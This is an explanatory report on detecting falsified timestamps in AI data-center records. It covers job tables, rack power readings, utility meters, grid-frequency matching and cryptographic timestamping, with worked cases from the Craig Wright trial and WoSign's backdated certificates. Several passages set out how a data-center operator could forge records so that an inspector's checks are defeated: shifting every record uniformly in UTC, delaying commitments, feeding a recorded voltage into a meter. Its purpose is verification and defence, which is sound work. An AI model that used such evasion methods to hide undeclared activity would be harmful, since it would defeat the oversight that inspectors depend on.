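Vanini and colleagues found several such time anomalies after they set a Windows computer back by almost four hours. The security log recorded the change directly, from 17:01:26 to 13:07:31, and the time service later logged a correction that matched it to within a second. The browser history was also out of order, with entry 117 at 16:55:34 and entry 118 at 13:21:29. The researchers also expected the intervals between regular events to become uneven, but the computer synchronized its clock only every nine hours and the test was too short to show this.

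Data-center systems record readings at much shorter intervals. If someone sets the rack collector's clock back two hours, the next 240 readings from each rack will repeat times already in the file. Setting the clock forward two hours leaves a two-hour gap.

### Order without timestamps

Record numbers and log line numbers show the order of events without giving a time. *Beyond timestamps* (Dreier, Vanini and colleagues, 2024) calls such data implicit timing information. Most software does not create these numbers to keep time, so a forger may not think to change them.

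Dreier and colleagues put each kind of information into its own "time domain", a set of values that an examiner can compare. Record numbers form one domain and timestamps another. A record that has both a number and a time links the two. If a chain of these links implies that an event happened before itself, at least one domain is wrong.

In a teaching case about an attempted killing on the evening of 26 May 2016, the suspect claimed to have been watching videos at the time, and her browser history seemed to confirm it. But entry 338 had a time of 19:49:05, while entries 373 and 378 had earlier times, 19:47:26 and 19:47:39. The times were out of order because the suspect had changed the clock to create an alibi.

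Their prototype needed up to two minutes to search about 800 entries, which would be too slow for a large job table. But to check a single numbered table, an inspector only has to sort it by number and look for times that go backwards.

The method depends on knowing how the software assigns numbers. A counter can return to zero when it reaches its limit, and some programs reuse the numbers of deleted records. In Slurm, a requeued job keeps its number but gets a new submit time, so an unaltered table can contain a low job number with a late submit time. Dreier and colleagues suggest splitting a domain at the point where its numbering changes. A split can remove a false contradiction or hide a real one, so the inspector needs a documented reason for each split.

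### Testing a history for the clock

An anomaly shows that a clock jumped, but not what it did before and afterwards. Willassen, in *Hypothesis-Based Investigation of Digital Timestamps*, proposed assuming a complete history for the clock and then looking for timestamps that contradict it. The history is a formula,

clock time = true time + *d*(*t*)

where *d*(*t*) is the clock offset at each moment. The simplest hypothesis is that the offset was always zero.

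Willassen's first test uses cause and effect. If event 1 had to happen before event 2 could, their timestamps must satisfy

timestamp 1 − *d*<sub>1</sub> ≤ timestamp 2 − *d*<sub>2</sub>

where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the assumed offsets at the two events. One pair that breaks this rule refutes the hypothesis. In Willassen's example, a cause has a timestamp of 9 February 2003 and its effect has one of 12 December 2002, so the clock cannot have been right throughout.

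The three jobs above refute the zero-offset hypothesis in the same way, since the scheduler numbers jobs consecutively. If the inspector instead assumes that the clock was 13 hours slow for a few minutes from 15:00, the corrected submit time of job 81,241 is 15:00. That time fits between those of its neighbours, so the new hypothesis passes.

The second test is to look for times that a clock should have skipped when it jumped forward. In central Europe, for example, local time went straight from 02:00 to 03:00 on 29 March 2026. An entry stamped 02:30 that night cannot have come from a clock that followed the change, so either the clock was set wrong or somebody wrote the time by hand or by script.

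When clocks return to winter time, the hour from 02:00 to 03:00 repeats, so a rack with a reading every 30 seconds should have 240 readings bearing those times. A script that generated fake readings from a list of local times might produce only 120. Leap seconds could in principle expose similar mistakes, but the last one was at the end of 2016, too long ago to help with most AI records.

Willassen calls a hypothesis that passes these tests "consistent". Showing that the hypothesis is correct would require observing the clock at every moment of its history. More timestamps and more causal pairs make a consistent hypothesis more credible, but the first test can't detect an offset that is the same at both events, because it cancels out. The hypotheses "always right" and "always two hours slow" therefore get the same result.

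*Timestamp evidence correlation by model based clock hypothesis testing* (Willassen, 2010) also bases the test on a model of the actions that affect timestamps in the system. A model for Slurm would have to include the new submit time of a requeued job and the artificial end time that the "runaway" repair creates. Without them, the test would find contradictions in genuine records.

### The disk dated 2007

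Craig Wright, an Australian computer scientist, claimed to be Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin. In a case before the High Court of England and Wales, he produced as evidence a copy of a computer's disk, supposedly unchanged since 31 October 2007. The court concluded in its *Findings Regarding COPA's Pleaded Forgery Allegations* (2024) that Wright planted documents on the copy in September 2023, and that the editing took place with the computer's clock set to 31 October 2007.

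The false clock gave the documents suitable dates, but the disk contained other evidence:

- Transaction logs, which the original computer's Windows XP did not keep, recorded edits on 17 September 2023.
- Identifiers that Windows creates during some file operations included 17 from 19 September 2023.
- Some files had creation times later than their last modification.
- The planted documents came from a different user account than more than 99% of the user files on the disk.

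Experts for both sides agreed that someone had edited the disk between 17 and 19 September. Wright blamed a hacker, but the judge rejected that explanation.

Investigators could use a check based on the transaction logs to find backdated data-center records. For example, if the operator upgraded the scheduler in March, a job record dated January should not contain a field that only the new version writes, unless the upgrade converted old records.

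### Backdated entries

If the operator adds a job on 20 March with times on 3 March, the since-boot test won't detect it because no clock was wrong, and the times in the entry may look correct. But Slurm's accounting database gives each new row the next index number. When jobs are sorted by that number, the false one appears among the jobs of 20 March. To avoid this, the operator would have to find an unused number from 3 March or overwrite a real job.

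Databases can also keep a log of changes in the order they took effect. The inspector should ask for that log and for any backup made between the entry's stated date and the date it was added, since a backup from 10 March should already contain every job that ended on 3 March. If the job never ran, there will also be no matching power use or network traffic. Invented flow records would have to fit the running sequence numbers in NetFlow version 9 and IPFIX, if the collector kept them.

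The order of changes exposed other forgeries in the Wright case. Wright relied on accounting records that supposedly showed a 2008 purchase of the domain name bitcoin.org. According to the High Court of England and Wales, an expert listed the entries in the order the database received them and found clear evidence of backdating. Someone had created the records in May and June 2023, during the litigation, as Wright's own expert agreed.

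An outside party's record settled a dispute over an earlier set of accounts. Wright made entries in them on 6 and 7 March 2020, but said his solicitors had taken screenshots of the accounts before then, using login details received in late 2019. The solicitors told the court they first received the details on 9 March 2020.

### The WoSign certificates

WoSign was a Chinese certificate authority, a company that issues the digital certificates browsers use to check a website's identity. Industry rules banned new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated algorithm, from 1 January 2016, and browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date. WoSign set that date itself, so it could evade the ban by backdating a certificate to December 2015. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, describes in *WoSign and StartCom* how it investigated 62 certificates dated 20 December 2015.

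That day was a Sunday. WoSign issued certificates of this type almost entirely during office hours on Chinese working days, so regularly that a graph of the times shows the lunch break. The times on the 62 certificates were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* notes that this would fit a program that changed each certificate's date but not its time of day.

Six of the 62 certificates also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs. These timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. A certificate authority has to obtain the timestamp before it signs the finished certificate, so WoSign must have signed the six later than it claimed.

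Mozilla compared this gap with WoSign's normal practice, in which some delay between the two times was ordinary. Of the 898 certificates of the same class with such timestamps, most had a gap of less than three hours, and none except the six had a gap of more than 51 hours.

An earlier version of Mozilla's list also used the order of log entries as evidence of timing. The entries in WoSign's public log ran in approximate date order up to 31 December 2015 and were followed by 64 certificates dated 20 December. The current version omits this point. The order in which a company uploads certificates is weaker evidence than a timestamp inside one.

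WoSign at first attributed the six certificates to a software bug and described most of the others as normal orders. In October 2016 it admitted backdating 64 certificates, some deliberately and some through bugs that triggered the same process. Mozilla had by then proposed to stop trusting its new certificates, and later did. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* names the backdating as the most serious of its findings.

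Wright and WoSign both left evidence that they either did not know about or could not change. Forgeries that left none would not have become public, so these two cases are a poor guide to how often a careful operator would be caught.

### Shifted entries and the stretched job

When an operator changes only the recorded start or end of a real job, its record number stays the same. The order of end times doesn't reveal the change either, because jobs of different lengths normally finish out of order. The change shows up as one large residual among normal ones. If the recorded start is an hour too early, the first hour of the recorded job will have no corresponding power draw. If it is an hour too late, the job's power draw will begin an hour before the recorded start. The false period may also overlap another job on the same accelerators, which the scheduler would not normally allow.

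Suppose the declared job at the example site ran from 02:00 to 11:00. Half of its 4,000 accelerators then went idle, and the other 2,000 ran undeclared work until 14:00. The operator changed the job's end time in the job table to 14:00 but altered no other record. If an idle accelerator draws no power, the records from 11:00 to 14:00 compare as follows.

| Record | Expected if the job ran until 14:00 | Actual |
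|---|---|---|
| Rack readings | 4.8 MW from the job's racks | 2.4 MW |
| Each of twelve utility totals | 1.2 MWh from the job | 0.6 MWh |
| Utility total for the three hours | 14.4 MWh from the job | 7.2 MWh |
| Flow records | Traffic among all the job's servers | Traffic among half of them |
| Customer's copy of the bill for the whole job | 48,000 accelerator-hours | 36,000 accelerator-hours |

The rack readings date the change best. All 4,000 accelerators drop at 11:00, and half return to full load after a ramp-up of about three minutes. The first utility total is therefore short by up to 0.72 megawatt-hours instead of 0.6. The flow records also date the change to within about a minute.

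An operator who noticed the problem could edit the rack readings and flow records and bill the customer for the full twelve hours. But the customer might object to paying for 12,000 accelerator-hours it did not use, and the electricity company's totals would still be 0.6 megawatt-hours short every 15 minutes.

Clock error cannot explain the shortfall, which lasts three hours, because the error bounds of the job table and the utility meter add up to only about 15 minutes. An error in estimating the rest of the site's load is a more serious possibility. If that estimate could be wrong by 0.4 megawatts, each total is uncertain by 0.1 megawatt-hours, one-sixth of the shortfall. The inspector should also check whether another job on about 2,000 accelerators ended at 11:00, since the resulting drop in the site's load would match the shortfall.

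Real accelerators draw some power when idle. At 0.2 kilowatts each, the 2,000 idle ones would use 0.4 megawatts, and the shortfall would be 0.5 megawatt-hours in each total, or 6 megawatt-hours over the three hours.

The energy shortfall is due entirely to the idle accelerators. The undeclared work used 6,000 accelerator-hours and drew as much power as the declared job would have drawn on the same chips, so the two look the same on the meter. If the operator had run other work at full load on all 4,000 accelerators, the utility totals would have matched the false job table except for a brief dip at 11:00.

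The shortfall alone doesn't prove that anything undeclared ran. The declared job could have continued on half of its accelerators after a failure, or all 4,000 could have run at half power. To find out, the inspector needs to know which servers were busy, what programs they ran and which storage they used.

### Common shifts

Now suppose the operator moves every record forty minutes later, so that the example job appears to run from 02:40 to 14:40. If *a* and *b* are the original times of two events in minutes, the difference between the new times is

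(*a* + 40) − (*b* + 40) = *a* − *b*

The first full-load rack reading still comes 206 seconds after the logged start, as in the alignment above. The job numbers still rise with time and causes still precede effects, so Willassen's first test shows no inconsistency.

The operator cannot change the times in the electricity company's copy of the meter data. Excluding the ramp-up, the meter recorded 1.2 megawatt-hours more than the job table accounts for in each of the intervals starting at 02:00 and 02:15, and 0.8 more in the next one. The surplus totals 3.2 megawatt-hours, or 4.8 megawatts for forty minutes. After 14:00, the meter recorded 3.2 megawatt-hours less than the job table implies.

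A shifted job has a surplus at one end and an equal shortage at the other. A stretched job has only the shortage, so the surplus distinguishes the two.

The company that carries the site's Internet traffic may hold a second independent record. If the job began by downloading a large data set, the carrier's traffic totals should rise when the download actually happened. An outside cloud provider's activity log can date individual requests more precisely. The provider also rejects requests when the site's clock is wrong by more than a few minutes, which limits how far the operator can shift times by setting the clocks wrong while the site runs. Editing the recorded times afterwards avoids that limit.

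Shifting all of a site's records by the same amount for a limited period can still leave traces in those records. If the operator moves one week's records forty minutes later, each rack's file will have 80 missing readings at the start of the week and 80 overlapping ones at the end. Since-boot times will jump at both edges unless the operator changes them too. Records in local time can also end up with impossible values. For example, a genuine entry from 01:50 on the night of the spring clock change would move to 02:30, a time that did not exist. An operator who shifts the whole history in UTC avoids all of these mistakes.

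### Innocent causes

Heinzl and Nissl advise ruling out clock error, mistaken identity and ordinary operations that preserve old timestamps before treating a mismatch as evidence of manipulation. At a data center, mistaken identity could mean that the inspector assigned a rack to the wrong job.

| Sign | Possible innocent cause | Question that helps to separate it from forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Step in the residuals | A restart, a clock correction or a software update | Does the system log have a matching event, and did every record that uses this clock move by the same amount? |
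| Record numbers out of step with times | A requeued job, a late import or a counter that restarted | Did other records that went through the same process change in the same way? |
| Effect before its cause | Rounding or recording delay | Is the gap larger than the separate early and late limits allow? |
| Job without power | A stalled job, one server still writing results, or missing readings | Do the server logs show the job's processes still running? |
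| Power without a job | Hardware tests, or a "runaway" repair that set the job's duration to zero | Does a maintenance record or repair command from that time account for it? |
| Difference of exactly one hour | A wrong time zone or daylight saving setting | Does it affect every entry, and does it begin or end on a clock-change date? |
| Record written long after its stated time | Copying after the job ended, a network failure or a bill revision | Did other records from the same period arrive equally late? |

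If a timestamp anomaly has an innocent cause, that cause should explain its details as well as its existence. WoSign (2016) reported 16 pairs of certificates that were identical except for start times 1 to 204 seconds apart. It said that its management system had sometimes received no response from one signing server and sent the request to a second, and that both had then signed. The pairs date from between 5 January 2015, when the company added the second server, and 9 April, when it found the fault. Mozilla treated this as a minor bug.

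Mozilla also found innocent outliers among the gaps between certificate dates and outside timestamps. The certificates involved all had start dates of 27 July 2016, when WoSign reported a connection problem with Google's log servers.

Some supposedly old entries in Wright's accounting records were associated with very recent versions of the accounting software. Wright said updates had caused this, but the High Court of England and Wales pointed out that updates would have given every entry the same version, and the entries had different versions.

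Sometimes no single record shows whether an entry was backdated, and the inspector has to compare complete accounts of what happened. Mozilla did this for two certificates that StartCom, a company WoSign had bought, issued to an Australian payment firm. Both were dated 20 December 2015, but one first appeared in a public log on 8 June 2016, the day after the firm's old certificate expired. If the date was genuine, the firm had turned to a new supplier six months early, while that supplier was closed to the public for an upgrade, and had then waited until its old certificate expired. Mozilla thought it more plausible that the firm had needed a banned certificate in 2016 and StartCom had backdated it, which WoSign later admitted.

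Some honest jobs will also look suspicious by chance. In the alignment of the rack readings, 95% of new honest jobs should fall within about 17 seconds of the fitted line, so an inspector who checks 1,000 honest jobs should expect about 50 to fall outside that range. A job that fails one such test needs to be checked against a different record before it counts as a finding.

### Grading a finding

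Vanini and colleagues grade their results on the C-Scale, which the forensic scientist Eoghan Casey proposed in 2020. It runs from C0, for evidence that contradicts a hypothesis, to C6, for extremely strong support. The grade depends on how many independent sources agree and how hard they are to tamper with. Examiners grade the same evidence under competing hypotheses, so they are less likely to overlook an innocent explanation.

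For a file created on the computer with the altered clock, the researchers graded "the clock was wrong" at C4.5 and "the clock was right" at C1. They based these grades on the logged time change, the out-of-order records and a nearby anchor. In the earlier test with a correct clock, the anchors were weak, so the researchers graded both hypotheses at C3. They raised the grade for a correct clock to C4 after a search found no anomalies.

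Resistance to tampering also depends on whom the evidence favours. An operator has a reason to forge rack readings that support its job table, but hardly any reason to forge readings that contradict it. So in the stretched-job example, the 11:00 drop in the operator's own rack readings deserves more weight than readings that matched the job table would have. An inspector might grade the drop C4 as evidence that the job did not stay at full load until 14:00, and C5 once the electricity company's totals confirm it.

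Other conclusions about the same job need separate grades. The inspector would want the database's log of changes to show that somebody edited the end time, and would need server or network records to show that 2,000 accelerators ran undeclared work. In the WoSign case, Mozilla similarly claimed cryptographic proof only for the certificates with outside timestamps and called the evidence against the others circumstantial.

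## Dating power records by the frequency of the electricity grid

To detect a common shift, an inspector needs a source of time that the operator can't alter, and the electricity supply can provide one. Mains voltage alternates at about 50 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second) in much of the world and about 60 Hz in the Americas. The frequency rises slightly when power stations generate more than customers use, and falls when they generate less. Controllers pull it back towards its nominal value, but demand changes unpredictably, so a long sequence of small rises and falls is very unlikely to occur twice.

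The sequence of frequency values is almost the same everywhere on an interconnected grid. In *Natural Timestamping Using Powerline Electromagnetic Radiation*, Li, Tan and Yau measured the frequency every second for an hour at two wall outlets 12 kilometres apart. It stayed within 0.1 Hz of 50 Hz, and the two sets of readings typically differed by only 0.0002 Hz. An inspector can therefore date a device's frequency record by finding the same pattern in a reference recording with a trustworthy clock, even if the device's own clock was wrong.

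Forensic examiners have used this method on sound recordings for about two decades. It works because microphones often pick up a faint hum from mains equipment. In 2003, the Institute of Forensic Research in Cracow examined a 55-minute recording of two businessmen. The recorder's date differed by 196 days from the date witnesses gave. The examiners compared the hum with the grid operator's frequency records and found that the witnesses' date was correct.

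### Finding the match

If the record is a voltage waveform, the inspector first has to extract the frequency, for instance by timing each cycle from one upward crossing of zero volts to the next. A meter that logs frequency has already done this. The inspector then slides the series along the reference one step at a time and calculates how well it fits at each position. Hua, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability of Power System Frequency on Times-Stamping Digital Recordings*, use two measures of fit. One is the squared error, which should be as small as possible:

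*E*(*k*) = Σ (*f*(*n*) − *r*(*n* + *k*))²

Here *f* is the series under test, *r* is the reference, and *k* is the position. The other is the cross-correlation used earlier to align whole series, scaled so that a perfect fit gives 1:

*R*(*k*) = Σ (*f* − mean *f*)(*r*<sub>*k*</sub> − mean *r*<sub>*k*</sub>) / √(Σ (*f* − mean *f*)² × Σ (*r*<sub>*k*</sub> − mean *r*<sub>*k*</sub>)²)

where *r*<sub>*k*</sub> is the part of the reference that begins at position *k*. Correlation is convenient for meters because it ignores a constant error. A meter whose internal clock runs 20 ppm fast will measure a 50 Hz supply as 0.001 Hz too low, which changes *E* but not *R*.

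Some position in the reference always fits best, even if the reference doesn't cover the right day, so the inspector also has to check that the match is unique. Hua and colleagues took ten-minute pieces of real frequency data from central China and compared each with a full week of the same data. On average, about 1,000 positions had a correlation of at least 0.8, and about 30 had at least 0.99. Some of these were probably within a few seconds of the true position, since the frequency changes slowly, but a high correlation alone still doesn't establish a date. The inspector should compare the best match with the best one at least a minute or so away, and use a longer piece of the record if the two fit almost equally well.

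### How much recording is enough

Hua and colleagues also tested how often the best match was correct, meaning within ten seconds of the true time. They cut pieces at random from the Chinese data, added noise, and repeated each test 100 times. In the tests below, the noise had about 300 times the power of the mains signal, as it might in a sound recording.

| Length of the piece | Length of the reference | Correct matches |
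|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 30 seconds | 50 minutes | 20% |
| 1 minute | 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 minutes | Up to about 3 weeks | About 90% |
| 32 minutes | 23 days | 100% |

Lengthening the piece helps more than shortening the reference. Power meters connect directly to the supply and should have far less noise, so these results understate how well the method works for them. However, each test piece came from the reference itself, so the experiment left out faults in the recording device.

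The method works less well on real recordings. *An Agentic ENF Framework for Forensic Video Authentication Against Generative AI* (Wyton and Rehman, 2026) tested a public collection of 130 sound recordings against a 24-hour reference. Only 38% of the recordings had a usable trace of the grid frequency, and only 10% did with a more common extraction method. Searching the whole day dated the usable recordings to within about one second. A test of claimed times separated true from false perfectly on those recordings, scoring 1.0, but the score fell to 0.774 when the unusable ones were included, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In a less formal test, a reporter for WNYC Studios gave an expert three recordings and helped him narrow the search, and he dated each to within around ten seconds.

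The recording device can also create a false signal. Wyton and Rehman (2026), in *Frame Rate, Not the Grid*, found that a multiple of a camera's frame rate can fall in the same narrow band as the flicker of mains lighting. The software then reports a grid frequency with high confidence, although the signal comes from the camera. An instrument that samples voltage at a fixed rate might produce similar artefacts, so the inspector should test the same model on a supply whose frequency is known.

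### Timing devices by the power line

Engineers have used the same variations to synchronize computers, with much finer precision. Viswanathan, Tan and Yau (2018), in *Exploiting Electrical Grid for Accurate and Secure Clock Synchronization*, built a small sensor that measures the length of every voltage cycle. They placed pairs of sensors around Singapore and matched recordings from one sensor in each pair against ten minutes of data from the other. They counted a match as correct only if it identified the exact 20-millisecond cycle.

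Eight seconds of data were enough for every match to be correct on one floor of an office building. Matching took about a minute of data between two floors and 6.7 minutes between buildings 9 to 12 kilometres apart. Two sensors about 10 kilometres apart could then keep their clocks within about 0.1 milliseconds of each other on average.

Mains power arrives as three separate alternating voltages, called phases, and matches between sensors on different phases often missed the exact cycle. Heavy machinery also caused errors by disturbing the voltage nearby. At a circuit-board factory, 98% of one sensor's matches with a site 10 kilometres away were correct when the production lines were off, but 42% were correct when they were on. Even so, the largest error was about 220 milliseconds, which wouldn't matter for a job table that shows whole seconds.

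A sensor doesn't need to be plugged in to pick up the grid's signal. Li and colleagues used battery-powered devices to detect the weak electromagnetic field around power lines at five sites up to 24 kilometres apart. The median error was about 50 milliseconds for the better device and 150 milliseconds for a simple one with a wire antenna. *Timestamping using powerline electromagnetic radiation*, a description of the technology by the Singapore university SUTD, lists among its uses checking a device's clock while the device runs.

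*Resilient Clock Synchronization using Power Grid Voltage*, by Rabadi, Tan and colleagues, uses the voltage wave to measure how long a time message takes in each direction. The protocol therefore doesn't need NTP's assumption that the two delays are equal, and an attacker who delays messages can't bias the result as long as the network delays meet a condition that users can check. It kept errors below a millisecond over tens of kilometres in Singapore and Hangzhou. An inspector could use it to protect a trusted clock at the site from interference on the operator's network.

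### Which data-center records contain the frequency

None of the five records at the example site includes the grid frequency, so the inspector would have to ask what data other electrical equipment saves. The table lists typical features, which vary by model and settings.

| Equipment | What it usually stores | Value for dating |
|---|---|---|
| Power-quality meter on the main supply | Frequency at regular intervals, and short waveforms when something disturbs the supply | Good, if the operator turned on frequency logging |
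| Backup-power unit | Input and output frequency, often rounded to 0.1 Hz | Usually too coarse |
| Rack power unit | Power, current, voltage and energy, and sometimes frequency | Depends on the backup-power unit that feeds it |
| Utility billing meter | Energy totals | None from the totals |
| Server controllers and accelerator sensors | Power, temperature and similar readings | None |

Rounding can make an otherwise suitable log useless for dating. If the frequency stays within 0.1 Hz of 50 Hz, a meter that rounds to one decimal place can show only 49.9, 50.0 and 50.1. Steps of 0.01 Hz would preserve much more of the pattern, and steps of 0.001 Hz would be better still. The interval between readings matters less. Hua and colleagues lost less than 5% in accuracy when they took one value every 20 seconds from five-minute pieces with moderate noise. Most waveform captures last no more than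 a few seconds, which is too short for dating unless the inspector already knows the time to within minutes.

Whether a power record contains the grid's frequency pattern also depends on where the meter is. Many data centers protect their servers with a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A common type converts the incoming alternating current to direct current and then back to alternating current. While the grid is normal, the UPS usually matches its output frequency to the grid's, so a meter behind it may still record the pattern. On battery power, or if the operator has set a fixed output frequency, the UPS follows its own internal clock and the frequency stays almost constant. A meter behind a server's own power supply measures direct current, which has no mains frequency to match.

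On-site generators cause no difficulty while they are connected to the grid because they have to stay precisely in step with it, as Li and colleagues note. If the site disconnects and runs on its own generators, its frequency varies independently of the grid and will not match any outside reference. The equipment vendor Cyber Sciences lists generator starts, transfers and UPS changes among the events that an electrical monitoring system should timestamp to the millisecond. The inspector can use a log of these events to exclude periods when the site or the meter was not following the grid.

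The reference must come from the same grid as the power record and cover the same period. Wyton and Rehman report that public records exist for Britain and continental Europe, while access to US data is restricted and China does not publish its data. An inspector can also record a reference independently, since Hua and colleagues needed only a small transformer, a wall outlet and a computer. The recorder can be anywhere on the same grid, so a government that expected to inspect a data center abroad could run one at its embassy in that country. It would have to start recording before a dispute began, because a recorder can't supply data from before it was installed.

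### Detecting a forty-minute shift

Suppose the example site in the earlier case of the forty-minute common shift also had a power-quality meter on its main supply, which logged power and frequency every second. The operator shifted this log too, so its rise in power agrees with the job table's false start time of 02:40. The inspector takes ten minutes of the meter's frequency data, stamped 06:00 to 06:10, and looks for a match in a reference record of grid frequency for the whole day. The best match is at 05:20 to 05:30, with a correlation of 0.998, while the highest correlation elsewhere is 0.94. The meter's timestamps are therefore forty minutes ahead of the true time, and the job began at about 02:00.

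Unlike a comparison with the electricity company's totals, frequency matching needs no estimate of how much power the rest of the site drew. It also works in the middle of a job that draws steady power.

A twelve-hour log has 72 ten-minute pieces, and the inspector can match each one separately to find when it was recorded. If all of them are off by forty minutes, someone may have shifted the file or the meter's clock may have been wrong throughout. If the error changes from piece to piece, the inspector can look for steps and drift, as in the alignments above.

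### Forging the right pattern

The main objection to this method is that a forger can also look up the frequency. An operator who invents a job for 3 March can download that day's frequency data, or copy them from another meter on the site, and add made-up power readings. If the operator includes a little measurement noise, the invented log will match the reference as well as a real one. Wyton and Rehman explicitly exclude this attack from what their system can detect. They also found that AI-generated video flickers about as strongly as real footage, so a mains signal is not evidence that a recording is genuine.

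Examiners of sound recordings have some defences against forgery, such as checking that the hum's overtones, at multiples of the mains frequency, show the same variations. But a skilled forger can alter the overtones too, and a meter's table of frequencies has none to check. Detailed voltage waveforms are harder to invent because they include local disturbances, like those at the Singapore factory, that a distant reference lacks. However, an operator that has kept a real waveform from the site can copy it.

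The operator could also feed a recorded voltage signal into its own meter, since it controls the wiring between the meter and the grid. Rabadi and colleagues assume that nobody tampers with the grid's voltage, because doing so would take an enormous amount of energy. That assumption is reasonable for a whole grid, but replacing the input to one meter would take very little power.

A genuine frequency match also doesn't authenticate the other columns in the log. If the operator changes a power reading from 2.4 megawatts to 4.8 and leaves the frequency column alone, the frequency will still match.

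Frequency matching is most useful when the operator had no reason to forge the recording or did not think to alter the frequency data. A script that moves every timestamp by forty minutes may well leave the frequency column unchanged. A match can also correct the timestamps from an untampered meter whose clock was wrong. A clear mismatch is strong evidence of a false time once the inspector has ruled out a UPS, a separate generator and the wrong reference grid.

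To rule out later fabrication, the inspector needs a commitment to the log (a cryptographic fingerprint) made soon after the recording. Nobody can know the grid's exact pattern in advance, so a log that contains the pattern up to 14:00 cannot have been complete before 14:00. If an independent service received the log's fingerprint at 14:10, the log cannot have been written after 14:10. The operator would have had ten minutes to finish any forgery, although it could have prepared false power readings earlier and added the real frequencies as they arrived.

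## What trusted timestamps prove and what they leave open

The commitment that protects a power log against later fabrication works for any digital record, including job tables, flow records and bills. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, and nobody can feasibly find two different files that give the same string. The operator can therefore hand over the hash to commit to the file's exact contents without revealing them. A trusted timestamp adds a time supplied by someone other than the operator.

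### From a batch of records to a signed time

The usual procedure is RFC 3161, which Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, define. Suppose the example site uses it once an hour:

1. At 03:00, the operator's software copies all records written since 02:00 into one file and calculates its hash, which is 32 bytes long with the common SHA-256 function.
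2. The software sends the hash to the timestamping service, with the name of the hash function and a nonce (a random number that it uses only once).
3. The service adds the UTC time and a serial number, and signs the result with a secret key that it uses for nothing else. It never sees the records.
4. The software checks the signature on the reply, which engineers call a token. It also checks that the hash and nonce are the ones it sent, and stores the token with the file.
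5. Months later, the inspector calculates the hash of the file again, compares it with the one in the token, and checks the signature using the service's public key.

If the operator has changed a single character since 03:00, the hashes will not match.

The token can include the service's error bound. A time of 03:00:05 with an accuracy of one second means the service created the token between 03:00:04 and 03:00:06. Adams and colleagues order two tokens by the same rule as other timestamps, unless the service guarantees that its own tokens are always in the right order.

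### Linking and publishing the hashes

An inspector who relies on a signed token has to trust the service, which could sign any date it liked. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a method that would work even if the service colluded with its client. Their main proposal links each certificate to the one before it. Certificate number *n* contains

*C*<sub>*n*</sub> = (*n*, time, client, hash of the document, *L*<sub>*n*</sub>)

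where *L*<sub>*n*</sub> consists of the time, client and document hash from request *n* − 1, plus a hash of *L*<sub>*n*−1</sub>. The service also tells each client who made the next request.

Suppose the service tries to insert a certificate dated 3 March on 20 March. The next certificate from 3 March would have to contain the new document's hash, but another client has already held that certificate for 17 days. The service can't issue a certificate for a future date either, because it would need hashes that clients have not yet sent. A suspicious inspector can ask the neighbouring clients for their certificates and follow the chain as far as necessary. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of false clients long enough that the inspector gives up.

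In Haber and Stornetta's other proposal, the document's hash determines which clients must sign and date it as witnesses, so a forger can't choose them. If half of all clients would help a forger and the hash selects 100 witnesses, the forger would have to try about 10<sup>30</sup> hashes to get 100 accomplices. The scheme only works if the operator can't fill the list of clients with its own accounts.

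Publishing a hash makes a false chain much harder to pass off as real. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) build a tree by combining many clients' hashes in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains. The root can be printed in a newspaper, which libraries keep in many places. To prove that a document was in the tree, its owner needs only the hashes that joined it on the way to the root. For a million documents, that is 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. An operator can use the same structure within a batch to show the inspector one job record without handing over the others.

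The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show one of its hashes in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Publication in a newspaper dates a hash only to the day. The service can provide finer times by distributing roots more often, and a message on the Cypherpunks mailing list (1994) describes a plan to do so at intervals of less than a minute.

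Public logs, such as the Certificate Transparency logs that helped expose WoSign, apply the same idea online. Each log adds new entries to a tree and regularly signs and publishes the root. Anyone who kept an old root can check that the log has not removed any entries since.

Bitcoin's founding paper cites both of these timestamping papers. Bitcoin's blockchain is also a chain of hashes, and thousands of computers store it. Anchoring a batch means putting its hash into a blockchain transaction. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, but its rules allow a block's timestamp to be wrong by an hour or two.

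| Method | What the inspector has to trust | How closely it fixes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Signed token | The service's honesty, its clock and the secrecy of its key | Often a second or better |
| Linked certificates | Enough real clients who kept their certificates | The gap between neighbouring requests |
| Random witnesses | A client list that the forger does not dominate | The accuracy of the witnesses' clocks |
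| Newspaper | That surviving copies are genuine | One day |
| Public log | That the log shows everyone the same entries | The interval between published roots |
| Bitcoin | That nobody can rewrite a long stretch of the chain | An hour or two |

### What a timestamp proves

A valid timestamp proves that the file existed, in exactly its present form, no later than the stamped time plus the service's error. In the example, that limit is 03:00:06.

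A trusted timestamp does not prove that a file's contents are true. If an operator adds an invented job to the job table at 02:30, the service will timestamp it at 03:00 along with the genuine jobs. The timestamp also does not prove that the file was new when it was stamped. An operator could write false power readings for 3 March in February and have them timestamped on 3 March. For this reason, Haber and Stornetta treat a timestamp in general only as evidence that nobody backdated the document.

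Timestamps therefore protect better against backdating an event than against postdating it. In the earlier example of a live clock change, the scheduler's clock was two hours slow, so it recorded a 02:00 start for a job that began at 04:00 UTC. With hourly commitments, that entry would first appear in the batch stamped 05:00, although an entry from 02:00 belongs in the batch stamped 03:00. To avoid the discrepancy, the operator would have to commit the false entry before the job started.

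In the forty-minute common shift, the job began at 02:00 but the records show it starting at 02:40. An operator who planned this could hold every record back for forty minutes before committing it, and the batches would look normal. Detecting the delay still requires an outside record, such as the electricity company's meter data or grid frequency data.

### Adding a "no earlier than" limit

Any information that nobody could have predicted can set an earliest time for a document, as Bayer and colleagues explain and as the grid frequency does for a power log. A convenient source is a randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. If the operator adds the latest number to the batch before calculating the hash, then

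time the number became public ≤ time the file was finished ≤ stamped time + error

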